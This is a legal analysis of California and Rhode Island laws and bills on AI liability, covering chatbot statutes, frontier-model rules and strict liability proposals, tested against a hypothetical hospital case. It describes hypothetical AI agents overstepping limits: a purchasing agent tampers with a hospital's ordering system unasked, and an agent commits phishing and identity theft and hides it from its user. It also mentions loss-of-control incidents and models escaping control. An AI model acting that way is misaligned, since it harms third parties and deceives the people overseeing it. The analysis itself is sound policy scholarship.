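SB 243 also gives businesses their most plausible complaint about excessive litigation. It does not define what counts as one violation, so a missing notice might count once per user or once per conversation. If 100,000 users could each prove an injury and one violation, minimum damages would total $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law drew attention for this reason. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another industry group later opposed a related chatbot bill partly because of how it would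 interact with SB 243's private right of action, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The actual-injury requirement should prevent suits by people who merely noticed a missing disclosure, but courts have not yet decided what is enough to meet it.

In 2026, the legislature passed another bill on the subject, SB 1119, but left out the minimum. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text of the law, which is also called "Adam's Law", presumably after Adam Raine. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027, and fall on operators that let children use their chatbots. By default, a child may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child,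 or discouraging a child from taking a health or safety concern to an adult.

The Raines allege much the same conduct as that last item describes, and they have to persuade a jury that OpenAI was careless or that ChatGPT was defective. A future family could instead point to a specific statutory duty, but in many cases they would still have to argue about fault, because "reasonable measures" is close to the ordinary negligence standard. The default time limits are stricter, because an operator that fails to set them has violated the law even if it was otherwise careful. The child must still prove that the violation caused harm. Neither chatbot statute imposes strict liability, because neither makes an operator pay for harm when it has followed the rules. Both apply to whoever makes the chatbot available, so they don't cover a company that only supplies the underlying model.

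Under SB 1119, a child, or a parent acting for the child, can recover actual damages and attorney's fees. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Parents cannot sue under it for their own loss, so a bereaved family would still have to sue under wrongful death law. The private right of action covers only the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and content rules, which include limits on advertising during chats. Only public prosecutors can enforce the requirements for risk assessments and audits and the ban on selling children's personal information. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and the money goes to public enforcement bodies.

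Earlier versions of the bill were broader. Its history on CalMatters shows that it once required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and allowed punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant. That general duty would have covered dangers that nobody had thought to list. The enacted law covers listed dangers in more detail, so it is easier for operators to follow and courts to apply, but it may become outdated quickly.

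SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the break reminders. Because California statutes normally take effect on January 1, the reminders will lapse six months before the new protections begin unless another law covers the interim. SB 243's suicide-prevention protocol will continue to apply to users of all ages.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that SB 1119 was the only AI or privacy law of the 2026 session to create a private right of action. Legislators also abolished the private right of action that session for certain claims under the wiretap statute that lawyers have been using against website operators.

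### What became of AB 1018

AB 1018, the main California proposal on high-risk AI, concerned automated systems that make or shape important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, finance and health care. The 2025 version would have made developers test these systems for bias and given people the right to correct errors and appeal decisions. BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, which the Attorney General and other public bodies could have sought.

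The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records hospitals' opposition to the bill, which would have required them and other deployers to carry out impact assessments. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, held it back in September 2025 after objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025).

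Bauer-Kahan's bill was revived on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended, with amendments that substantially narrowed it, according to OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). The Senate amended it again a week later, and FastDemocracy's action history shows it ready for a final Senate debate on August 30. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) still listed it as not passed on September 1, the day after the session closed, so it appears to have died without a Senate vote, although a tracker can lag by a day or so. Even if it had passed, it would not have given victims a claim, given WilmerHale's finding about private rights of action.

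Newsom did sign a narrower law on automated decisions, SB 947, on September 30. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, and state agencies enforce it.

### The hospital example under these statutes

AB 316 applies to both companies in the hospital example, since the developer built the AI and the wholesaler used it. Neither can argue in its defence that the purchasing agent acted on its own. This helps the patient, because nobody asked the agent to touch the hospital's ordering system, so that would otherwise have been an obvious defence. The patient must still prove causation and either negligence or a defect, and the companies keep all their other defences.

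SB 53 gives the patient no money. One injured patient and $5 million in lost revenue are far below the statute's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The agent's conduct might still count as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, in which case the developer would have 15 days to report it. However, the statute does not define loss of control, and the developer could argue that the wholesaler gave the agent too much access. If a large developer failed to report, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the state. SB 53 exempts the report from public records requests, so the patient could not obtain it that way. The patient could ask the court to order the developer to hand over its own records.

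The chatbot statutes do not apply, since a purchasing agent is not a companion and SB 243 excludes bots that serve only a business's operations. AB 1018 would probably not have helped either, because ordering stock is not a decision about a particular person's job, home or treatment. In 2026 the legislature also passed AB 2575, a bill on AI that advises clinicians about diagnosis and treatment. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it would stop developers and deployers from defending themselves by pointing to a health worker's choice about whether to override the advice. The bill would not apply here because the purchasing agent gave no clinical advice.

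The hospital gains even less from these statutes than the patient does. AB 316 prevents the companies from blaming the agent for the lost $5 million, but the hospital's main obstacle is that the companies probably owed it no duty to protect its revenue, and none of the statutes creates one.

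## Why has California not enacted broader liability for developers?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the broadest bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and legislators have not sent him another like it. They have focused instead on disclosure, outside testing and emergency powers, and have left compensation for most AI injuries to the courts. One 2025 bill proposed to protect developers from lawsuits in return for safety certification. SB 1047 would not have given victims a new right to sue, however, so the veto hurt them less than some accounts suggest.

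### What SB 1047 would have done

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as some expensive modified versions. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, build in a way to shut it down, and write a detailed safety protocol. From 2026, the bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

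The central duty was to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which is the language of negligence, not strict liability. A separate clause banned the release of any model that posed such a risk, and was arguably stricter because it did not expressly require the developer to know about the danger. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how good its protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. None of these factors was conclusive, so matching the rest of the industry would not have been a complete defence.

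Critical harm meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a serious crime;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

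In the bill's final text, the $500 million figure defines the dangers that a developer had to guard against, not the damage that had to occur before the state could collect. The Attorney General could seek a penalty once a violation had caused any death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that carelessly released a model capable of a catastrophe could therefore have owed a penalty after a single injury. Stein and Harris (2025) misread the figure in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* when they wrote that the bill held companies liable only for mass casualties or for damage above that sum.

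The penalty could reach 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. SB 53, the weaker law Newsom signed a year later, caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

Stein and Harris also wrote that the bill would have let "harmed parties" seek accountability, but only the Attorney General could have sued over a breach of the safety duties. The Attorney General could have sought damages, punitive damages, and penalties, with the penalties going to a state enforcement fund. The bill did not say who would receive the damages, so a court might have passed them on to the people injured, but the bill gave those people no right to demand them.

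Victims would have kept their existing claims, and the bill might have made those claims easier to prove. It would have required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, which would have given claimants evidence. A claimant could also have tried to invoke the Evidence Code's presumption of negligence, though the developer would have replied that the bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, not individual injuries.

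Two less noticed clauses addressed attempts to avoid paying. One voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to customers. The other required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

In the hospital example, the Attorney General would first have to prove that the developer broke one of these rules, for instance by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of crippling critical infrastructure. An agent disrupting a hospital's ordering system without being told to is some evidence of that risk, although $7 million in losses is far less than $500 million. If the Attorney General proved a violation, the patient's injury would be enough for a penalty, which the state would keep. The patient would still have to bring a separate negligence or product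 liability claim. The bill placed no safety duties on the wholesaler, which did not train the model.

### The case for the bill, and the veto

Supporters of SB 1047 mainly argued that the dangers were serious enough to justify acting before a disaster. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of an earlier version, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies about risks including losing control of autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, also pointed out that the largest developers had already promised to test their models for such dangers, and that careless developers could already face tort claims.

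If negligence law already required reasonable care, the bill was less radical than its opponents said, but it also added less to existing law. Its main additions were to let the state act before anyone was hurt, require developers to write down their precautions, and allow a public official with a large budget to bring the case.

Wiener narrowed the bill in August 2024. Amendments replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" with one of reasonable care, removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, and limited the penalties that the Attorney General could seek before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes of this kind, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained critical. OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate the risks of frontier models.

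The most substantial objection concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing them, because the original developer could be responsible for what others did with their copies. The bill's text partly supports her warning. The duty of care extended to many modified copies, and the safety protocol had to address the risk that others would alter the model. However, the shutdown requirement applied only to copies that the developer controlled, and the bill covered only harm that resulted from the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. A company could still have published its model's weights, but because it could not recall them afterward, it would have needed good evidence that the model was safe to release.

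Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mostly to its scope. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that California might well need to act without Congress, but that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

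None of these objections was an argument against liability, and the message called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors. The objection about size looks weaker in hindsight, because SB 53 also singles out the most powerful models and the largest companies. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds. But SB 53 differs more from the 2024 bill in what it requires. It has no general duty of care and much smaller penalties, and those differences probably mattered too. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) describes massive industry opposition to the 2024 bill, although that does not prove that lobbying decided the outcome.

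### Did the 2025 report avoid the question?

Along with the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to study the subject. Its leaders were Li, the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former judge who wrote the *Southern California Gas Leak* decision. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

Stein and Harris complained that the report contained no "substantive consideration of AI liability". They compared Newsom's decision to commission it with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and predicted that meaningful liability legislation would stall until at least 2026. Both men had worked with the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which has campaigned for an AI liability regime.

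Their criticism is a fair description of the recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours more transparency, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. It also discusses how legislators should choose which developers a law covers. It recommends some legal protection for outside researchers who test models, but that concerns the testers' own liability. None of its main recommendations covers when a developer should compensate someone. This gap is surprising because one of the group's leaders had written a major opinion on who can recover damages for an industrial accident.

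The comparison with tobacco is harder to justify. Tobacco companies disputed evidence about a product that was already killing people in large numbers, whereas SB 1047 dealt mostly with disasters that had not happened. The prediction was also only half right. A general liability rule for developers did stall, but within four months Newsom had signed AB 316, which bars the defense that an AI acted autonomously, and SB 243, which lets people sue over companion chatbots.

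The pattern makes some political sense. By the time SB 243 passed, bereaved families had already sued chatbot companies, so legislators could see whom a right to sue would help. The frontier bills dealt with potential catastrophes that had no identifiable victims yet. A right to sue may also do little for the victims of a catastrophe if the damages exceed the company's assets, which is a better reason for legislators to focus on prevention.

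### Certification in exchange for protection

In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney proposed limiting developers' liability instead. Under the March version of his bill, SB 813, developers could submit their models to private bodies that the state had approved. If one of these bodies certified a model, the developer would be immune from civil claims over harm the model caused.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argued in detail for this kind of exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball thought that lawsuits were a poor way to set safety standards for AI. After a harm occurs, judges and juries decide case by case what counts as reasonable care, usually without technical expertise, so a developer cannot know in advance what the law requires. If legislatures set the standards instead, the technology may change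 before a detailed statute takes effect. Private certifiers could hire experts and update their rules quickly. The state would license and supervise the certifiers, and developers would join voluntarily to gain protection from tort claims.

Ball's proposal protected developers only when customers misused their models. That is much easier to defend than immunity for everything a certified model does, because the customer who misused the model remains liable. Nobody misused the purchasing agent in the hospital example, so Ball's protection would probably not apply, and the patient could still sue the developer. Under the March version of SB 813, a certified developer would have escaped both the negligence claim and the product liability claim. The patient could have sued only the wholesaler, which may have done nothing careless.

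The main difficulty with this exchange is that the victim gives up a claim without having agreed to anything, while the developer gains protection and the state gains influence over safety. A certifier can miss a fault, or the developer can be careless in a way that the certifier never checked. Competition between certifiers may make this worse, because a developer can choose the one with the easiest standards. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Ball responded that the state should revoke a lax certifier's licence, which would also end its clients' protection. That threat is useful only if officials notice the problem in time, and it would not help people already injured by a certified model unless the protection lapsed retroactively.

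An amended version of SB 813 replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Negligence claimants already have to prove that the defendant was careless, so the formal change was small, but jurors might have found it hard to call a developer careless after a judge told them to presume the opposite. The patient would have needed strong evidence, such as test results the developer had hidden from its certifier. The presumption should not have affected strict product liability, which does not depend on reasonable care.

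The bill kept changing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate by 31 votes to 7, and that by June 2026 it concerned a new state commission on AI safety standards. MLex (2026) reported the legislature's final approval on August 31, and Newsom signed it in September.

The enacted law appears to contain no protection from lawsuits. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, mentions neither immunity nor a presumption. It describes a voluntary framework, starting in January 2027, under which "independent verification organizations" will assess AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee the framework. The organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies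 they assess.

At trial, a developer could still offer a favourable assessment as evidence of care, and a claimant could use an unfavourable one to show that the developer knew about a danger. The risk of an unfavourable assessment gives companies a reason not to volunteer, and the law no longer seems to offer them much in return, though customers or insurers may ask for assessments anyway. Victims are probably still better off keeping their right to sue, even if fewer developers volunteer. The idea of trading liability protection for assessments survives elsewhere in American politics, and legislators in Illinois have considered a liability shield of their own.

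### The bills of December 2026

Newsom's position had shifted by autumn 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes a September order that revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including the "kill switch" for dangerous models. In November his administration published a report recommending new laws, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report proposes state safety standards, compulsory independent testing, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

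Compulsory testing would go well beyond SB 813, but all the proposals in the governor's announcement concern prevention and oversight, and none would change who pays after an injury. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Wiener responded to Newsom's change of position by saying "Welcome to the team". Newsom has said that the 2024 veto was "the right decision at the time".

Legislators introduced 21 AI bills on December 7, the first day of the new session, after companies disclosed dozens of incidents in which they lost control of AI systems. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors the two most prominent bills, AB 1 and SB 27, and neither can advance until the legislature returns in January 2027.

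AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, which Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) says could suspend a model's training, use or release. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill, adds that it would lower the computing threshold for a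 frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, is about the pace of AI development. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, risk reduction and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the share of computing power used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay a company's use of new models to automate its own AI research.

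AB 1 and SB 27 both include penalties, but neither appears to give victims a right to sue. Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 mentions only regulatory enforcement. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) likewise describes SB 27 in terms of reports, verification and powers for the Office of Emergency Services. Either bill could change substantially in committee, as SB 813 did.

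AB 1 could still help some victims. According to Lost Coast Outpost, it would lower SB 53's casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. If a developer then skipped a required risk assessment, the patient in the hospital example could argue that the statute was meant to prevent this kind of injury and ask for the presumption of negligence. Under SB 53, the developer could easily reply that the legislature was worried about much larger disasters. Even under AB 1, the patient would have to show that the missing assessment led to the injury, and the final bill could bar this use of its provisions.

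SB 27 would help the patient less. Even if the developer had exceeded its limit on computing power for research, the patient would need to prove that the excess caused the agent to interfere with the hospital's orders, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that.

Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports a bill that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. It may be the "developer liability" measure that White lists among the proposals Bonta supports. A separate bill would add certain AI agents to the state's definition of weapons of mass destruction, which could also expose people to prosecution.

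The reach of criminal liability would depend heavily on what a prosecutor had to prove about the developer's state of mind. A crime that requires recklessness would cover a company that ignored clear warnings, but not one whose careful tests had missed the problem. A crime that requires no fault would be harsher than strict liability in tort, because it would add punishment and the stigma of a conviction to compensation for the harm. Prosecutors must also prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much heavier burden than a civil claimant's, and this could be very difficult when even the developer cannot explain the system's behaviour.

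Criminal liability could still produce compensation, because California courts must generally order convicted defendants to pay restitution for their victims' economic losses. A business can qualify if it is a direct victim of the crime. In the hospital example, restitution might be the best chance of recovering the $5 million, since it does not depend on whether the developer owed the hospital a duty of care in tort. But the hospital would have to persuade the court that it was a direct victim of the agent's escape, and only a prosecutor could bring the case.

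## How would a strict liability statute for frontier AI work?

Rhode Island legislators have drafted three bills that would make AI developers liable without proof of carelessness. Representative Lauren Carson introduced H 5224 in January 2025, and Senator Victoria Gu introduced S 358, which had the same structure, that February. Carson introduced a rewritten version, H 8052, in 2026. None became law, but they show in detail how such a rule would work, and that it would be less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests.

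The Rhode Island General Assembly's press release *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) describes the gap the sponsors wanted to close. People who use AI to cause harm, or who should have foreseen the harm, are already liable. But if a model does something harmful that its user neither wanted nor expected, the user is probably not at fault, and the victim will struggle to prove that the developer was.

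In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil, a law professor who helped design S 358, imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this well enough that a careful user would not notice. To win under current law, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may be no such precaution.

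### Who would owe what to whom

Rhode Island's H 5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on market prices for cloud computing. California's SB 1047 had the same thresholds. A company that fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further on new data) also becomes a developer if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spends more than $10 million. The original developer apparently remains responsible for "derivatives", which include unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software.

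A model must exceed both thresholds, so as computing gets cheaper, the law would stop covering some models trained with 10^26 operations. The law also seems to contain a drafting error. Its cost ceiling for light fine-tuning is $1 million rather than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $5 million may be neither a covered model nor a derivative.

The bill makes the developer of a covered model strictly liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", but only for injuries to people who were not using the model. Weil argues that users already have some protection because they can switch to a competitor, while non-users have no such leverage. But the bill does not define "user". If a shop puts a chatbot on its website, the user could be the shop, the customer or both, and a customer who counts as a user cannot sue under the bill. The bill also excludes defamation claims.

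The injured person must prove actual harm and causation, as in a negligence case, and must also meet two conditions about how the harm occurred.

### The model's conduct and the user's expectations

One condition is that the model's conduct would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done the same thing. Weil's phishing agent clearly meets this condition, but a model that gives competent advice that happens to turn out badly does not.

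Some torts depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Under H 5224, the jury considers what it would infer about a person who acted as the model did in similar circumstances. If it would infer that the person knew the statement was false, it presumes that the model knew too. The developer can try to disprove this, but has to persuade the jury and may not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states. Oddly, the presumption covers only torts, although victims may also base claims on crimes.

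The other condition for holding the developer strictly liable is that neither the user nor any intermediary intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. Intermediaries include anyone who fine-tuned the model, built software around it or otherwise modified it. If a user or intermediary did intend the conduct or should have anticipated it, the victim has to rely on existing law, usually by suing that person.

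This condition could defeat the bill's purpose. If judges described the conduct as broadly as California courts describe risks when deciding whether a duty exists, users could almost always have anticipated it, and developers would rarely be liable under the bill. A business that anticipates a risk and takes sensible precautions is not negligent either, so the victim would again have nobody to sue.

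### The two defences

The developer can escape strict liability by proving that the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. This defense often restates the condition about the model's conduct, because conduct that would be negligent in a human falls below the human standard of care.

The defence matters more for torts that someone can commit despite being careful. Someone who unknowingly buys stolen goods and resells them is generally liable to the true owner for conversion, no matter how thoroughly they checked the seller. If an AI purchasing agent did the same after thorough checks, its developer would have a defence that a human buyer would not.

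The developer can also prove a "capabilities failure", which means that the model performed worse than its user intended or reasonably expected, but not in a way that would be a tort or crime for a human. For example, a scanning system that usually finds tumours too faint for any radiologist to see might miss one. The hospital expected the system to find it, but a radiologist who missed the same tumour would not have been negligent, so the developer would not owe the patient compensation under the bill. This seems right for a product that saves lives overall, since a developer that offered no such system would owe nothing.

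As drafted, the capabilities-failure defence is nearly the reverse of the condition about the model's conduct. The claimant has to prove that a human would have committed a wrong. To use the defence, the developer has to prove that a human would not have. The overlap is untidy but mostly harmless in H 5224, because a claimant who cannot meet the condition loses anyway.

### Why the rule resembles an employer's liability

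Under these clauses, liability depends on whether the model's conduct was wrongful, however careful the developer was. Vicarious liability works the same way. A delivery company must pay if its driver carelessly hits a cyclist, but usually owes nothing if the driver did nothing wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) contrasts liability for wrongful conduct with a "truly strict" regime, like the one for manufacturing defects, which some leading scholars recommend for physical injuries from AI. The Rhode Island bills would not create a truly strict regime.

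Anat Lior drew the comparison with employers in a 2020 law review article that Alexander and colleagues cite. Rose (2026), a privacy campaigner, made the same comparison to Rhode Island's House Judiciary Committee, arguing that companies are liable for the wrongs of human employees, so AI vendors should be liable for the systems that replace them. Victims can already sue a vendor, contrary to Rose's claim that it "can't be sued" at present, but they need to prove negligence or a defect.

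The comparison between developers and employers is imperfect. An employer is normally not liable for what an employee does outside the job, such as using the company van to settle a private quarrel, but the bills target conduct that nobody asked for. The business that puts an agent to work is also usually the deployer, which makes the developer look less like a delivery company than like a driving school, which does not pay for its graduates' accidents. The best reason for treating the developer as the employer is that the developer can change how the model behaves.

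Chenevert (2026), writing for the Rhode Island Business Coalition, disputed that reason, arguing that a model's original developer can see little of how others use it and that deployers are often best placed to manage and monitor the risks. That is a good argument for holding careless deployers liable, as negligence law already does, but it is much weaker when the deployer monitored the system sensibly and the model misbehaved anyway.

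### The hospital example under H 5224

Suppose the hospital example took place in Rhode Island and the developer's model exceeded both thresholds. The patient was not a user and suffered a physical injury. A human buyer who tampered with a hospital's ordering system without permission would probably have committed a crime, and would also have been careless towards patients who needed the drugs. If the wholesaler had no reason to expect the interference, a patient who proved causation could recover the $2 million from the developer, even if the developer's testing was the best in the industry.

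If the wholesaler had ignored signs that the agent was straying, the strict liability claim would fail. The patient would have to sue the wholesaler for negligence, or the developer under existing law.

The hospital's $5 million claim depends on whether its lost revenue meets the required "actual harm element" of a negligence claim. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, local businesses lost because the gas company owed them no duty, not because lost income isn't harm. If a Rhode Island court agreed, the hospital's lost revenue would count. The hospital could then argue that the agent's conduct was a crime or an intentional tort, neither of which depends on a duty of care. The developer would reply that actual harm means physical harm, and that the bill's official explanation mentions only "individuals injured by artificial intelligence". The hospital's argument is plausible, but judges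 may doubt that legislators meant to abandon an old limit on liability without mentioning it.

The developer would have a defence if a supplier's website had instead wrongly listed the hospital's order as a duplicate of the wholesaler's, and the agent had cancelled it for that reason. A careful human buyer would also have cancelled the order, so the agent would have met the human standard of care. Under the bill, the developer would not have to pay for the patient's injury, even though it is just as serious.

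A capabilities failure could happen without the agent ever touching the hospital's system. The wholesaler supplies the hospital and relies on the agent to predict shortages, which the agent normally does far better than any person. If it misses one and the drug runs out, the agent has fallen short of what the wholesaler reasonably expected, even though a human buyer who missed the same shortage would not have been negligent.

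### What changed in 2026

H 8052, which is also titled *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), kept the comparison with human conduct and the presumption about mental states but changed almost everything else.

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and their derivatives | Any AI system |
| Who is a developer | Whoever trains such a model, or fine-tunes one at great expense | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model |
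| Who can sue | Injured non-users | Anyone injured |
| When a user or intermediary takes the developer out of the bill | They intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | They intended the conduct or it resulted from their negligence |
| What a successful defence defeats | The strict liability claim | Every claim, including those under existing law |

H 8052's new wording on users and intermediaries is a clear improvement. If the wholesaler knew that agents sometimes stray, limited this agent's access and checked its logs, H 5224 might have blocked the patient's claim because the wholesaler anticipated the problem. Under H 8052, the developer would pay because the wholesaler was not negligent. The sponsors' 2025 press release had already described the exception in terms of negligence.

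To win against the developer, the patient seems to have to prove that the wholesaler was not negligent, but a claim against the wholesaler requires proof that it was. If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, the patient could lose both claims. A rebuttable presumption that users and intermediaries took reasonable care would fix this, but neither bill has one.

The new defences could leave some victims worse off than they are today. The defences in H 5224 applied only "to strict liability", whereas H 8052 calls them "absolute" and applies them to claims under the common law and existing statutes. In the tumour example, the patient might currently argue in a product liability case that a safer design was feasible. H 8052 would let the developer defeat that claim by showing that a human radiologist would not have been negligent.

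The rewritten H 8052 still uses the term "covered model" in both defences and in its definition of fine-tuning, but no longer defines it. A court would probably read the term to mean any AI system, although a claimant could argue that the defences no longer apply to any system.

None of the three bills got out of committee. On February 11, 2025, the House committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). The Senate committee did the same in March with S 358, which had nine sponsors, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists that bill as dead from June 20. H 8052 was also held for further study on March 26, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists it among the bills that failed that year. Legislators instead passed narrower laws on companion chatbots,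 AI in mental health treatment, and telling patients when AI documents their medical visits.

### Which of TechNet's objections stand?

TechNet, the technology industry group that also criticised California's AB 316, opposed both House bills. Its letter on H 8052, TechNet (2026), is the most detailed criticism, and some of it is right.

Its opening argument is that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". This is wrong as stated. A developer that has to pay for injuries saves money by preventing them, and under these bills it owes nothing if its model behaves as a careful person would. Gu defended the 2025 bill by arguing that it would encourage developers to take precautions. Developers would lose legal protection only for precautions that did not work. Whether the bills would produce more safety than negligence law is a separate economic question.

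TechNet also wrote that strict liability is typically reserved for inherently dangerous activities. As Gabison and Xian note, courts also apply it to many product claims, and the product in *Greenman* was a home workshop tool. The warning that Rhode Island would become a "national outlier" was more reasonable, though it may become less so. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a proposal in that state to make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care.

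The strongest objection concerns open-source developers. Under H 8052, a student who fine-tunes a small model and publishes it is a developer, and could owe damages if a stranger's product built on that model injures someone years later. The bill excludes harm that a user or intermediary intended or negligently caused, which covers most misuse. It does not exclude accidents that happen even though users and intermediaries took reasonable care, and a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it.

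H 5224's thresholds would have protected the student, but Gilrein (2025), writing for TechNet, also objected to them, calling the $100 million figure arbitrary and likely to become outdated. An imperfect threshold still seems better than none, because it confines liability to companies that can insure against it.

TechNet argues less persuasively that AI systems have no intent or knowledge, and that the presumption creates an "unworkable legal fiction". The jury only has to decide what it would infer about the mental state of a person who did the same thing, which juries do all the time. It does not have to decide whether the model has a mind. The law already treats companies as having intentions, usually by attributing their staff's intentions to them. Without the presumption, a developer could defeat a fraud claim over Weil's phishing agent just by pointing out that software has no intent.

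The presumption does make it easier for plaintiffs to win, as Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, complained in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). It is also unclear what evidence could rebut it. A record of the model's reasoning might help, if it showed that the agent had mistaken the hospital's system for the wholesaler's. But many accidents would count as ordinary negligence, which does not usually require proof of intent, so the presumption would hardly matter in those cases.

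TechNet is partly right that the defences are vague. It argues that no human standard of care exists across everything a general-purpose model can do. The bill does not need one, because it applies only the standard for the function the model was performing when it caused the injury. The purchasing agent, for example, would be compared with a human buyer. The objection has more force when no human does the job, such as monitoring millions of transactions at once. A capabilities failure will also be hard to define, which matters more in H 8052, where it can defeat every other claim. TechNet did not mention that feature, which would benefit its members. It instead proposed defences based on reasonable care and recognised safety frameworks, which would largely turn the bill back into negligence law.

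The bill requires only that the model's conduct caused the injury. The last objection, that nobody can easily trace an injury back to "a specific development decision", therefore rests on a misreading. A negligence claimant does have to connect the harm to a particular decision by the developer, so the difficulty is an argument for the bill.

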